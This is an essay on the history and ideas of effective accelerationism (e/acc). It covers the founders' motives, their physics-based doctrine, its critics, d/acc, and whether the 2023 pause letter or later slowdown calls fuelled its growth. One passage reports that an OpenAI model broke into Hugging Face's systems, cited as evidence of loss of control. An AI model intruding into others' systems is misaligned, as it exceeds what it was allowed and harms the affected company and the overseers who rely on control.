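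"Memes are upstream of capital and technology," he said in an interview that AlphaGrowth transcribed. He meant that culture influences what people buy and how they vote, and therefore which technologies get built. In his view, engineers who ignored culture would leave others to shape it. Insults were part of his effort to shape it. He told Andreessen that some people had become depressed from reading about AI doom and that he had heard of suicides, though he gave no details. He told Grimes that ridicule can calm people who are very afraid of something.

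Grimes granted that extreme attacks on doomers might be fit memes in the short term, but asked how fit a meme really was if it backfired and led to regulation. She disliked reducing the subject to "doomers vs accelerationists nothing in between". She said that repetition was the first rule of propaganda and worked even on very smart people. She warned the founders that they risked creating their own "e/acc death cult", whose members would think the only way to oppose doomerism was to rush ahead without understanding the machines.

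She advised them to describe the future they wanted without constantly mentioning doomers, and to use new anonymous accounts for their sillier jokes. She thought any tweet from an AI account with more than 30,000 followers could cause chaos among the general public.

bayeslord replied that there was a big difference between choosing a message because it would spread and finding a catchy way to express something one believed. The founders had only ever done the latter, bayeslord said. The difference is real but hard to preserve on Twitter. Suppose a founder posts ten things he sincerely believes, and the one that insults doomers gets the most likes. If he then posts more like it, he has said nothing he does not believe, but the platform has picked his subject for him.

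### Buterin's d/acc

On 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Vitalik Buterin published the essay "My techno-optimism". Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was also enthusiastic about technology, but he thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". He wanted to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He was more cautious about AI because he took seriously the possibility of it causing human extinction.

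Buterin kept the "/acc" suffix but did not want a fight between two teams. He wrote that e/acc supporters could see d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc, and that effective altruists could see it as a new name for one of their own ideas, developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. The labels "doomer" and "decel" fit him poorly, because he worried about extinction, which made him a doomer in the broadest sense, but also wanted a great deal of technology to arrive sooner.

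One difficulty with his proposal is that many tools serve both purposes. Software that finds security holes helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. But d/acc gave people who liked technology and feared some of it a name for their position. Less than a year later, Bristow and colleagues listed it alongside e/acc as a separate identity.

### The insults enter politics

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. Sacks had sided with Altman in the OpenAI crisis and later became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. By April he had left that job and launched a super PAC, which can raise unlimited money for political campaigns.

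His phrase is a variation on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and the companies that supply them. On 4chan, "doomer" meant a lonely young man who had stopped trying, but Sacks uses it for a group he portrays as organized and well funded. Andreessen had made a similar accusation against safety researchers in June 2023.

The Inquirer named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, as two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Both were early investors in Anthropic. But rich donors do not explain why the public dislikes AI. People who have never heard of Yudkowsky can resent it because they fear for their jobs or are tired of bad chatbots.

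Some critics used the word "doom" against the AI companies. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined "doom trolling" for their habit of frightening the public about their own products, according to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into*. Emily Bender had complained in March 2023 that warnings about AI's power helped to sell it, and Newport's phrase made a similar suspicion about executives easier to repeat.

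"Decel" moved even further from its original targets during Donald Trump's second term, when 404 Media applied it to the president. *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocked effective accelerationists for methodically harming their own cause. Trump was not an AI safety advocate, so the insult makes sense only if a decel is anyone who slows technology down, for whatever reason. Beff Jezos had used the word that way in March 2023, and now a publication that disliked his movement was doing the same.

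## Did the movement define itself mainly against AI safety advocacy?

The answer depends on whether one looks at the founders' motives, their ideas or their later supporters. Mockery of effective altruists helped bring e/acc's founders together and gave the movement its name, but the doctrine they wrote down in July 2022 is mostly about physics and markets. Many later supporters seem to have wanted relief from criticism of the tech industry in general, and some had no special interest in AI.

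### Why the founders began

Asked in the March 2023 Space with Marc Andreessen how e/acc had started, Beff Jezos said that he and a few others had met on Twitter, "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that", according to diyhpl.us. Effective altruism was popular, so they decided to "troll them a bit", and the name came out of that.

But he also said the group was mocking a broader target, the "hall monitor complex", by which he meant everyone who wanted to control other people's lives and so, in his view, held civilization back. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers were probably the hall monitors he and his friends ran into most often.

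bayeslord had a more specific worry. In 2019 Nick Bostrom had published a paper called "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", about what might happen if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilization. In bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, Bostrom recommended a world government, constant surveillance of everyone and police who act before a crime takes place. Bostrom's own version was more conditional, since he was asking what it would take to survive if such an invention appeared. But bayeslord found the idea more believable after the pandemic, and more alarming as Sam Bankman-Fried gained political influence. bayeslord recalled discussing it with Beff Jezos "back last January", which probably means January 2022, four months before they announced e/acc.

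Beff Jezos told Grimes that he started e/acc partly because of the harm done by the "EA or doomer mind virus". He expected fear of AI to reach the mainstream soon, and said that without a viral "counter-movement" nobody would have any immunity to it. He made these remarks a few weeks after Eliezer Yudkowsky's Bankless interview, so they are better evidence of what he wanted in March 2023 than of what he wanted the year before.

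In the same conversation he gave another account, which he called "the original point of the movement". According to diyhpl.us, he said the founders were machine learning engineers at big tech companies who opened anonymous accounts to speak without a public relations department censoring them. He said friends who worked on powerful technology were becoming depressed because everyone told them they earned too much for making things that were bad for the world. He wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". He had similarly told Andreessen that e/acc began among talented engineers who felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy" and needed to hear that they could quit and start a company.

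He had done so himself. According to The New Atlantis, he left his job after three years, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and eventually took out a loan to start a company. He bought $100,000 worth of GPUs and built workstations at home. He complained on Twitter that big tech companies selected for "pure status-seekers rather than builders".

This resentment has little to do with AI safety advocacy. An engineer can feel guilty about a high salary or an addictive app without having read Yudkowsky, and a manager who stalls a project with meetings is not doing so out of concern about human extinction. Beff Jezos called both the engineers' guilt and the fear of AI a "mind virus", which makes the two motives look more alike than they were.

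Verdon's later accounts differ in emphasis. In a December 2023 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he pointed to a general pessimism about technology in late 2021 and early 2022. He thought such pessimism was "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely. He said the "basis of our movement" was opposition to a growing uniformity in how people think, run companies and do AI research.

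In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, apparently from mid-2026, Verdon gave his opponents a larger role in his account. He said that when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, a little over three years earlier, "every AI lab was a doomer lab" and he thought the place needed an "ideological counterbalance". But that would put his arrival around early 2023, when e/acc already existed, so the remark better explains why he continued than why he began.

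Later in the same recording he told John Greer, who was working with Hsu on a documentary film, how he had chosen his public position. He said Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject ended up at two extremes. Whatever he thought about the balance between safety and speed, he decided to take the "antipodal point", directly opposite the prevailing view. If this is true, he based what Beff Jezos said partly on what AI safety advocates were saying, though his private beliefs may not have depended on them.

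Nearly all of this is recollection, and he may have shaped the story to suit his listeners. The best evidence from the time is his tweet of 1 June 2022 about machine learning engineers fed up with AI's would-be gatekeepers. The tweet mentions both the proud engineers and the hated gatekeepers, so he probably did not invent either motive afterward.

### From physics to capitalism

In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out their doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It begins with about thirty short points that form a chain of reasoning from physics to economics and then to morality. It then lists seven more points addressed to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists".

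The chain begins with dissipative adaptation, a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in food or sunlight. Entropy is, roughly, disorder, and using up free energy increases it. England proposes that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that better absorb that energy and release it as heat. Life would be the most striking result. Verdon illustrated the idea to Fridman by comparing a rock with a person of similar mass, who produces far more heat.

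The founders traced the theory to work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. One simple form of Crooks's result, for a system whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature, is:

chance of a process ÷ chance of the exact reverse = e^(heat released ÷ kT)

Here T is the temperature, k is a constant of nature and e is about 2.718. Because the heat is in the exponent, a process that releases a lot of heat is enormously more likely than its reverse, which is why the ash from a burning log never turns back into a log.

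From this the founders concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. That claim goes far beyond the equation, which compares a process with the same process run backward and does not by itself rank two different futures. England's theory is an attempt to go further, but Émile Torres called it highly speculative in Truthdig, complained that Verdon presents it as settled science, and doubted that he understands it properly.

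The founders then built upward from life:

- Living things make copies of themselves because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
- Intelligence is a quicker kind of adaptation, which lets a creature find patterns that help it get resources.
- Consciousness appears when intelligence becomes large and complex enough, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature.
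- Companies and states are "meta-organisms", made of many people as a body is made of many cells, and they compete for resources too.
- In a market, resources flow to the companies that are most useful to civilization. Capitalism as a whole therefore finds resources and puts them to use, which the founders considered a form of intelligence.

These are all positive claims that don't depend on opposing anyone, and a physicist who had never heard of AI safety could have written them.

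Opponents appear in the next part, on variance and central control. The founders argued that nobody can steer a civilization from the top. They said planners cannot see everything that happens in a vast, changing system. Even with total surveillance, planners would have to reduce what they saw to a model simple enough for humans to understand. Information also gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can ruin the whole structure. The founders thought it better to let many competitors try different things, and they cited Ronald Fisher's theorem about variance in support.

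Beff Jezos later illustrated this with the pandemic. He told Andreessen that China set one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different ones and so found the best compromise much faster. The example is weak because he mostly considered economic damage, and the United States lost more than a million people to the disease.

This is a familiar argument for free markets, aimed mainly at government planners. The founders brought in AI only toward the end of the passage. They wrote that the market should work out what to do with a new technology, which would be much better than "fear-mongering". They contrasted themselves, as opponents of heavy regulation, with the "anti-AGI factions of EA", the only time they named effective altruism in the first thirty points.

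The founders' argument ends with the "will of the universe". They reasoned that if physics favors larger and smarter civilizations that use more energy, people should help bring them about. They had "no particular allegiance" to biological bodies, and Beff Jezos expected that minds would have to move into machines to reach the stars.

### The answer to "AGI alarmists"

The founders addressed their critics in the seven remaining points. They argued that smarter beings will win out naturally, because intelligence helps them find resources, and compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth. Humans would never have existed, they wrote, if earlier species had been able to stop others from branching off and overtaking them. They thought that trying to keep civilization as it is would end in catastrophe.

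The notes did not answer the best-known argument for AI safety, that a badly designed AI might kill everyone. They argued instead that nobody should mind if something smarter takes over from humans, which is unlikely to reassure people who fear that outcome. If their main purpose had been to refute AI safety advocates, they would presumably have argued that the disaster was unlikely.

The two sides come close to a real disagreement on one point, which is how likely the universe is to fill with "zombies", machines that are highly intelligent but not conscious. The founders told readers not to worry about zombies because conscious machines would outcompete them. Torres pointed out that Bostrom had listed the replacement of people by unconscious machines as a possible existential catastrophe, so both sides would regard a universe full of zombies as a terrible outcome. The founders gave no evidence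 that consciousness helps a machine compete. It may have helped animals, but an AI could turn out to do the same things without it.

The founders also misjudged their opponents, writing as if people who worry about AI want to preserve humanity exactly as it is. According to Torres, the most prominent longtermists don't want that. Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded effective altruism, thinks that keeping humanity as it is now could squander most of its potential.

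### Can physics show what is good?

The main objection to the doctrine is that a physical tendency cannot show what people ought to do. A reader commenting under the notes imagined a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but would rather not, because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and her nutrients should feed younger living things. The doctor's explanation of the nitrogen cycle may be correct, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment. Torres made the same objection more bluntly, writing that any undergraduate philosophy student would recognize the fallacy.

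Verdon began his reply to Hsu by criticizing how effective altruists measure value. He thinks they tend to measure good by pleasure and bad by suffering, though he admitted he did not know whether all of them do. In his view, pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature and its genes will last. Pain warns of danger, and a breakup hurts because it lowers the chance of having children. He argued that people who chase pleasure for its own sake end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos. He would rather measure persistence directly, and he uses captured energy to do so because physicists can define it exactly.

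The Kardashev scale ranks whole civilizations by how much energy they use. A type 1 civilization uses all the energy available on its planet, a type 2 all the energy of its star, and a type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. Verdon advises young people to find whatever work would do the most to move humanity up the scale.

He is right that pleasure alone is a poor goal, and many philosophers with no interest in e/acc agree. But being precisely measurable does not make something good, since a civilization's garbage can be measured precisely too.

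His slogan "accelerate or die" is a better reply. He argues that whatever people care about, whether their children, their ideas or their species, has to survive, and that those who stand still lose to those who grow. This argument does not require the universe to have a will. But it makes growth a means of survival, so people who care most about human survival should want faster AI only if it makes that survival more likely. Whether it does is the factual dispute about risk that AI safety advocates wanted to have all along.

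Hsu told Verdon that some people would reject any future without humans in it, however magnificent. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution favors creatures that want to pass on their genes, but he thought people should view the competition impartially. He did not explain why someone who values humanity should be impartial about its disappearance.

He also told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, yet he warned that a world government might stifle it. If progress cannot be stopped, it is hard to see why it needs a movement. He answered that people can at least avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way. But in the same interview he had said that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, so he seems to need the ordinary idea of harm.

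Verdon told Hsu that only the name was a response to effective altruism, and that he and the other founders had built the framework "from the ground up" from physics. The notes largely support this account. They do not mention pleasure or suffering, so the contrast with effective altruists' ethics that was prominent in his explanation to Hsu seems to have come later. Over the years, he has increasingly explained his own idea of the good by contrasting it with theirs.

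### A reaction to ten years of criticism

People may have joined e/acc for different reasons than its founders had for starting it. Nadia Asparouhova wrote in The New Atlantis that e/acc had clear adversaries, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, even if its goals might be unclear. But she did not think those quarrels could explain its sudden popularity, because many of the people who adopted it did not work on AI.

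Asparouhova looked for the explanation in the 2010s. For years the press had celebrated young founders, and people in tech were used to being liked. Resentment was already building over rising rents in San Francisco and the effects of phones and social media on people's attention. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, politicians put part of the blame on tech companies. Asparouhova argued that people in the industry then lost their sense of identity and went looking for a new one.

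Some people in tech felt remorse and tried to make technology more responsible, as Tristan Harris did. Others read Nick Land and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who wanted to replace liberal democracy with monarchy. In 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a new field that would study how progress happens. Garry Tan became heavily involved in San Francisco politics. Asparouhova thought e/acc came from the same state of mind, and described it as a "cultural mirror" for people who wanted to be proud of building things again.

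She supported this mostly with history, and did not report asking supporters why they had joined. But what several of them said fits her account. Andreessen told the founders that for fifty years people who fought progress had received the moral credit for it. Amjad Masad said that strangers kept replying to his posts with "oh that's e/acc", and that when he finally read the founders' work, it explained the world in ways he already understood. Both said this before the pause letter. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* presents e/acc as a new instance of a spirit the writer already admired in the Italian futurists and in older movements that dreamed of expanding into space. He considered adopting the label after noticing it in the profiles of many people he liked.

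Other recruits joined because of AI. Peadar Coyle, the audio founder in London, had seen e/acc as a reaction to talk of doom. Verdon told John Greer that he often hears from former "full doomers" who had been depressed about the future and started companies instead of joining an AI safety lab. Verdon has an interest in repeating such stories, but they are plausible, and for those people e/acc was an escape from AI safety.

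Timing is a harder problem for Asparouhova's explanation. The backlash she described peaked several years before e/acc existed, and famous investors adopted the label only in 2023. Years of criticism may have created an audience for e/acc, but they cannot explain why that audience appeared when it did. Something more recent must have triggered it, and the obvious candidate is the sudden prominence of AI.

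### Support for alignment work

Both founders said repeatedly that they supported alignment, which is hard to reconcile with a movement that existed mainly to oppose AI safety. In a post Asparouhova quotes, bayeslord said that nobody should claim any longer that e/acc did not want people to work on alignment. bayeslord called this work "reliability engineering" and considered it valuable.

This is what one would expect if e/acc was mostly about pride in engineering, as Asparouhova argued, since engineers like machines that work. But bayeslord also said that the founders wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They were happy for researchers to make AI safer, but did not want anyone to use safety as a reason to restrict who could build it. In the Space with Grimes, bayeslord's examples of harmful ideas were requiring a license to use an advanced GPU and sabotaging the factories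 in Taiwan that make the chips. The license requirement resembles proposals that advocates were making, but sabotage was much further from anything in the pause letter.

The founders' support for alignment therefore shows that they did not oppose AI safety research, but it is not evidence that they accepted AI safety advocacy, because the demands they rejected came from its advocates.

The founders of e/acc were not always clear about what they opposed. One of them, bayeslord, wondered aloud whether they were criticizing alignment, safety, reliability engineering, "dooming" or the work of Yudkowsky's institute, and conceded that the choice of words mattered more as the audience grew. Followers who knew e/acc only from its jokes could easily conclude that it opposed all of these. Verdon has since softened his position slightly. He told Greer that he no longer believes in pure decentralization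 and that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", although he had not yet seen a proposal he liked.

### A family dispute?

Torres thinks the conflict is much smaller than it looks. Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes that people will use technology to redesign themselves, build superhuman minds and spread through space. Torres described the quarrel between e/acc and longtermism as a "family dispute" within this group.

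Effective accelerationism has clear resemblances to the AI safety movement. Verdon named his company Extropic, after a word the extropians had made popular decades earlier. Ord has proposed adding a fourth type to the Kardashev scale, for a civilization that uses the energy of the entire universe. Yudkowsky's institute began in 2000 with the stated mission of speeding up the arrival of AI. When someone on X asked whether there was a version of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other dangers, Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute, replied that it was called "doomer".

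Torres acknowledged that the two sides disagree. Longtermists think human-level AI might destroy humanity, while accelerationists think the danger is tiny. Longtermists want governments to step in, and accelerationists trust competition among many AI systems. Longtermists also want to maximize the total amount of value in the universe, whereas Verdon wants to maximize energy. But Torres thought these differences were small compared with the cosmic future both sides hope for, and considered both sides dangerous.

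In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepted part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligent descendants of humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, although a medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice that both parties believe in elections, free speech and equality before the law.

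But Brennan argued that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Some work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. In Brennan's view, Torres treats a varied group as if it had one ideology, which makes it harder to discuss the specific questions that matter, such as how likely advanced AI is and how dangerous it would be.

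Torres's claim of a shared vision, if right, strengthens the case that e/acc defined itself by opposition. Longtermists also want to fill the universe with conscious minds, so that goal doesn't distinguish e/acc from them. The movement differs from longtermism mostly in its confidence that AI is safe, its trust in markets and its hostility to regulation, all of which put it in conflict with AI safety advocates. Brennan's objection weakens this conclusion, because e/acc's hopes of expanding into space do set it apart from the many effective altruists who work on malaria.

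Torres's map is also a poor guide to people's positions on AI development. Brennan pointed out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the building of more powerful AI, which Verdon opposes stopping.

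## How much of the growth can be credited to the letter?

The pause letter may well have sped up e/acc's growth, but nobody seems to have published figures that would show it. The few available numbers link faster growth to a much later event, when Forbes revealed Beff Jezos's name in December 2023. Just afterward, he gained followers roughly ten times faster than he had on average until then. When people renewed calls for AI to slow down in 2025 and 2026, with far more support inside the industry, e/acc does not appear to have revived.

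### How to test the claim

If the letter sped up e/acc's growth, e/acc should have grown faster after 29 March 2023 than its earlier trend and the other events of that spring can explain. One could check this with archived copies of the @BasedBeffJezos profile, which show its follower count on a given day. Two copies from before the letter and two from after would give the followers gained per day in each period.

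That simple comparison could find an effect where there was none. Accounts that spread by word of mouth tend to gain more followers each day as they get bigger, because more people repeat what they post. Suppose an account doubles every 90 days, from 5,000 followers to 10,000 and then to 20,000. It gains about 56 a day in the first period and 111 a day in the second, although nothing special has happened. A fairer test compares percentage growth:

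daily growth rate = ln(later count ÷ earlier count) ÷ days between them

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The imaginary account grows by about 0.77% a day in both periods, so the formula correctly finds no change. If the letter mattered, the real account's growth rate should have risen at the end of March. The correction is probably needed because, according to AlphaGrowth, Guillaume Verdon said in a February 2024 Space that the community had grown "exponentially".

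### The missing numbers

No follower count from before the letter seems to have been published, so nobody can work out either version of the test. Accounts of the movement also lack weekly search figures for "e/acc". Google offers these figures, but only relative to the busiest week, and a rarely searched term can show up as zero for months. Searches are also an imperfect measure of support, because people look up things they have merely heard of or dislike.

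Twitter's limits on access to its data only partly explain why e/acc's growth is hard to measure. In 2023 the company ended the free access that academics had used to search old tweets, which made it much harder to count how many tweets mentioned e/acc each week. The changes also affected smaller users. Xenogothic's *The Wiki Show* (2023) mentions a bot that they had just made redundant. But the limits did not affect Google's search figures or saved copies of profiles. Even before 2023, Twitter's tools gave researchers an account's current follower count but not its past ones.

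Companies that track social media may still have useful follower counts. Fortune (2022) used daily counts from one such company, Social Blade, to show that conservative politicians were gaining followers and liberal ones were losing them when Twitter agreed in April 2022 to sell itself to Elon Musk. Similar counts for Beff Jezos and bayeslord from January to June 2023 would show whether their growth changed and on which day. The dates on which people added "e/acc" to their profiles would be even better evidence, because following an account does not mean agreeing with it.

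Verdon's follower counts give a rough measure of how fast his account grew before and after Forbes contacted him. He told Fridman that he had "just reached 50K followers" at the time. His earlier account was still active in June 2022, and he lost it shortly before Musk took over Twitter that October. The new one was therefore 13 to 18 months old and had gained an average of 90 to 125 followers a day. By the time Santiago Cortés wrote about the unmasking in early December, it had 67,100. If it gained the extra 17,100 in one week, it grew by about 2,400 a day, and if it took two weeks, by about 1,200.

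Many of the newcomers were presumably just curious about a man in the news, and the average doesn't show any earlier jumps, including any in the spring. Followers of the old account who found its replacement may also have inflated the new account's early growth. Still, three quarters of Beff Jezos's followers in early December had arrived before Forbes named him, though nobody can say how many of those came before the letter.

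### Rival explanations

The letter's effect is hardest to separate from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, two weeks before the letter. Millions of people could see that AI was improving quickly. Daily data might show whether e/acc's growth picked up on 14 March or on 29 March, but people kept talking about both events for months. The letter was also partly a response to GPT-4, so if interest in e/acc rose that spring, GPT-4 could have caused both the interest and the letter.

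Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article came out on the same day that the letter made headlines, so the timing of the growth can't be used to separate their effects. The article was partly a reply to the letter, so the letter deserves some credit for any reaction to the article. But Yudkowsky's position was much easier for accelerationists to attack, and Marc Andreessen's June essay criticized his proposal for airstrikes on data centers instead of the pause.

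The letter had little to do with Andreessen's backing. In early March he was already asking the founders whether he counted as e/acc, and in the same conversation Amjad Masad told them they seemed to "dominate" the other offshoots of accelerationism, according to diyhpl.us. The podcast debate and the Space with Grimes followed within about ten days. Growth had probably begun to speed up before anyone outside the Future of Life Institute's circle had seen the letter, so any test that starts on 29 March would have to allow for that earlier growth.

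Verdon gives more credit to Musk. He said Twitter had locked him out of his first account after he posted that COVID had come from a laboratory, and that he could not get back in because he had signed up with a throwaway email address. He later thanked Musk for buying the platform and letting people discuss ideas that Verdon thought would once have got them banned. Musk's purchase may explain why the Beff Jezos account survived, but it came five months before the letter, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden change that spring.

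Musk's ownership also makes follower counts harder to interpret. On the night after the sale was agreed in 2022, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene gained 41,181 followers, while Michelle Obama, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez each lost more than 10,000. Fortune could not tell how much of this came from people leaving or joining Twitter. The politicians had done nothing that day to cause these changes, so a good study of e/acc would compare its accounts with similar tech accounts that never used the label.

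The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 is the event most likely to have made e/acc famous, as Citation Needed suggested, and the unmasking and the burst of new followers came soon afterward. But the crisis cannot explain why investors had already put "e/acc" in their profiles that summer. Daniel Bashir told Santiago Cortés in a December interview that he had noticed the label on more and more profiles "a few months ago", which also fits the summer better than late March.

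### Does anyone credit the letter?

In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova came closest to crediting the letter with the growth. She wrote that effective accelerationists were reacting to the "anomalous behavior of tech leaders" who worried about their own work, and gave the pause letter as her first example. But she traced the movement's wider popularity to the tech backlash of the 2010s, so in her account the letter provoked accelerationists more than it recruited them.

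Verdon did not mention the letter when someone asked him in the February 2024 Space how e/acc had started. He said that after the first Spaces and blog posts, he and bayeslord had "pumped the gas on the memes". Then, by his account, he moved to Silicon Valley, where each new acquaintance led to others, until strangers recognized him in the street. Founders tend to credit their own efforts, but Verdon had no obvious reason to hide the letter's role, since it would have fit his claim that the movement was fighting back against people who wanted to control AI.

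Roose reported that by December the movement had spread from Twitter to parties and hackathons in the San Francisco Bay Area and beyond. These events could have kept people involved, whatever first drew them to the label online.

The most direct evidence that the letter helped accelerationists comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who opposes them. He thought the letter was deeply flawed and did not sign it, but was glad at the time that it existed. In October 2025, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he called this a mistake. For years, he wrote, people had used the letter "as a club" against anyone who thought advanced AI might be dangerous, by claiming that all such people wanted a pause. He also thought it had weakened the effect of the extinction statement that followed two months later.

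Mowshowitz followed these arguments closely, so he was well placed to notice this. But he gave no examples in that passage, and his complaint was about how opponents argued, not how many there were. A movement can use a letter against its opponents without gaining any members from it. This letter may even have become more useful in that way once the six months had passed without a pause or a disaster.

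### After the 2024 election

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, took White House jobs on AI policy. In 2023, Andreessen and the founders of e/acc could only argue against AI safety advocates in public. Now some of the officials who would decide how to respond to the advocates' demands shared much of the accelerationists' outlook, which helped investors who wanted faster AI more than the e/acc label had.

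Three prominent calls to slow or stop some AI development followed over the next two years, but their demands all differed from the pause letter's.

| Call | Who made it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support |
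| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI research later |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Deliberate pacing of the most advanced AI, with independent evaluators inside the labs |

### The superintelligence statement

In the October 2025 statement, "superintelligence" means AI that can do much better than people at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and the total had passed 32,000 by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it. The signatories were much more politically varied than the pause letter's. They included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

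Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that it sounded harmless only because it did not say how the ban would work. He thought the world would need an enormously powerful organization to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that such an organization might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Krishnan agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

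Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had precisely defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a ban on child labor is far easier to enforce. He also objected to requiring that superintelligence first be shown to be safe, because he did not see how ordinary research could continue under that requirement. Mowshowitz thought the requirement would affect very little in the near future if, as many critics believed, superintelligence was still years away.

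Ball's fear of a global authority resembles the one bayeslord got from Nick Bostrom's paper. But Ball and Krishnan did not need e/acc to make the argument heard, since one of them worked in the White House and the other had just left it. There is little evidence that the statement brought the movement many new supporters. Within months, people on LessWrong were discussing whether e/acc had died.

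### "Pacing the Frontier"

In a letter of 28 July 2026, people who build AI warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune).

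By the next day it had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quoted an estimate of how many people had signed at each of the three largest labs:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because the employee numbers came from LinkedIn. But OpenAI, which had been absent in March 2023, took part this time. Its chief scientist signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed, and said it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for slowing AI in case the world needed one. He had not necessarily changed his mind, because the earlier statement had called for a ban and this letter called only for preparation.

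The organizers seem to have learned from 2023. Mowshowitz praised them for writing "pace" instead of "pause" or "slowdown", and thought they had tried to appeal to the White House by mentioning the government's existing work on monitoring new models. Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, was glad the letter existed but called "pace" a weasel word and wished the signatories had said plainly that society might need to stop. The timing also helped. About a week earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which made the loss of control the organizers warned about sound less hypothetical.

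Critics answered within hours. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed accusations of virtue signaling, naivety about China, and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules or their enforcers to its own advantage. Others asked why the labs wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The letter's answer was that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz added that many people had cried "international tyranny".

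The replies of Beff Jezos, bayeslord and other e/acc accounts are hard to document, as they were in 2023, but an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy expected trouble from "my accelerationist followers". viemccoy promised to fight any permanent pause and any "bureaucratic hell" of impossible requirements, and told them they all wanted to eliminate death and disease. In 2023, the letter's supporters and the accelerationists were mostly different people with different audiences. This time viemccoy, who had an accelerationist following, had signed and was asking for patience.

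The most prominent opposition that week came from the heads of very large companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) discussed the employees' letter alongside one that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had organized four days earlier in support of open models, which anyone can download. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published his own plea on the same day as the employees' letter, arguing that giving everyone "personal superintelligence" would keep a few companies and governments from controlling the future. The founders of e/acc had made a very similar argument since 2022, but they no longer had to make it themselves because Huang and Zuckerberg could do so without the e/acc label.

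### Amodei's call and "regulatory capture"

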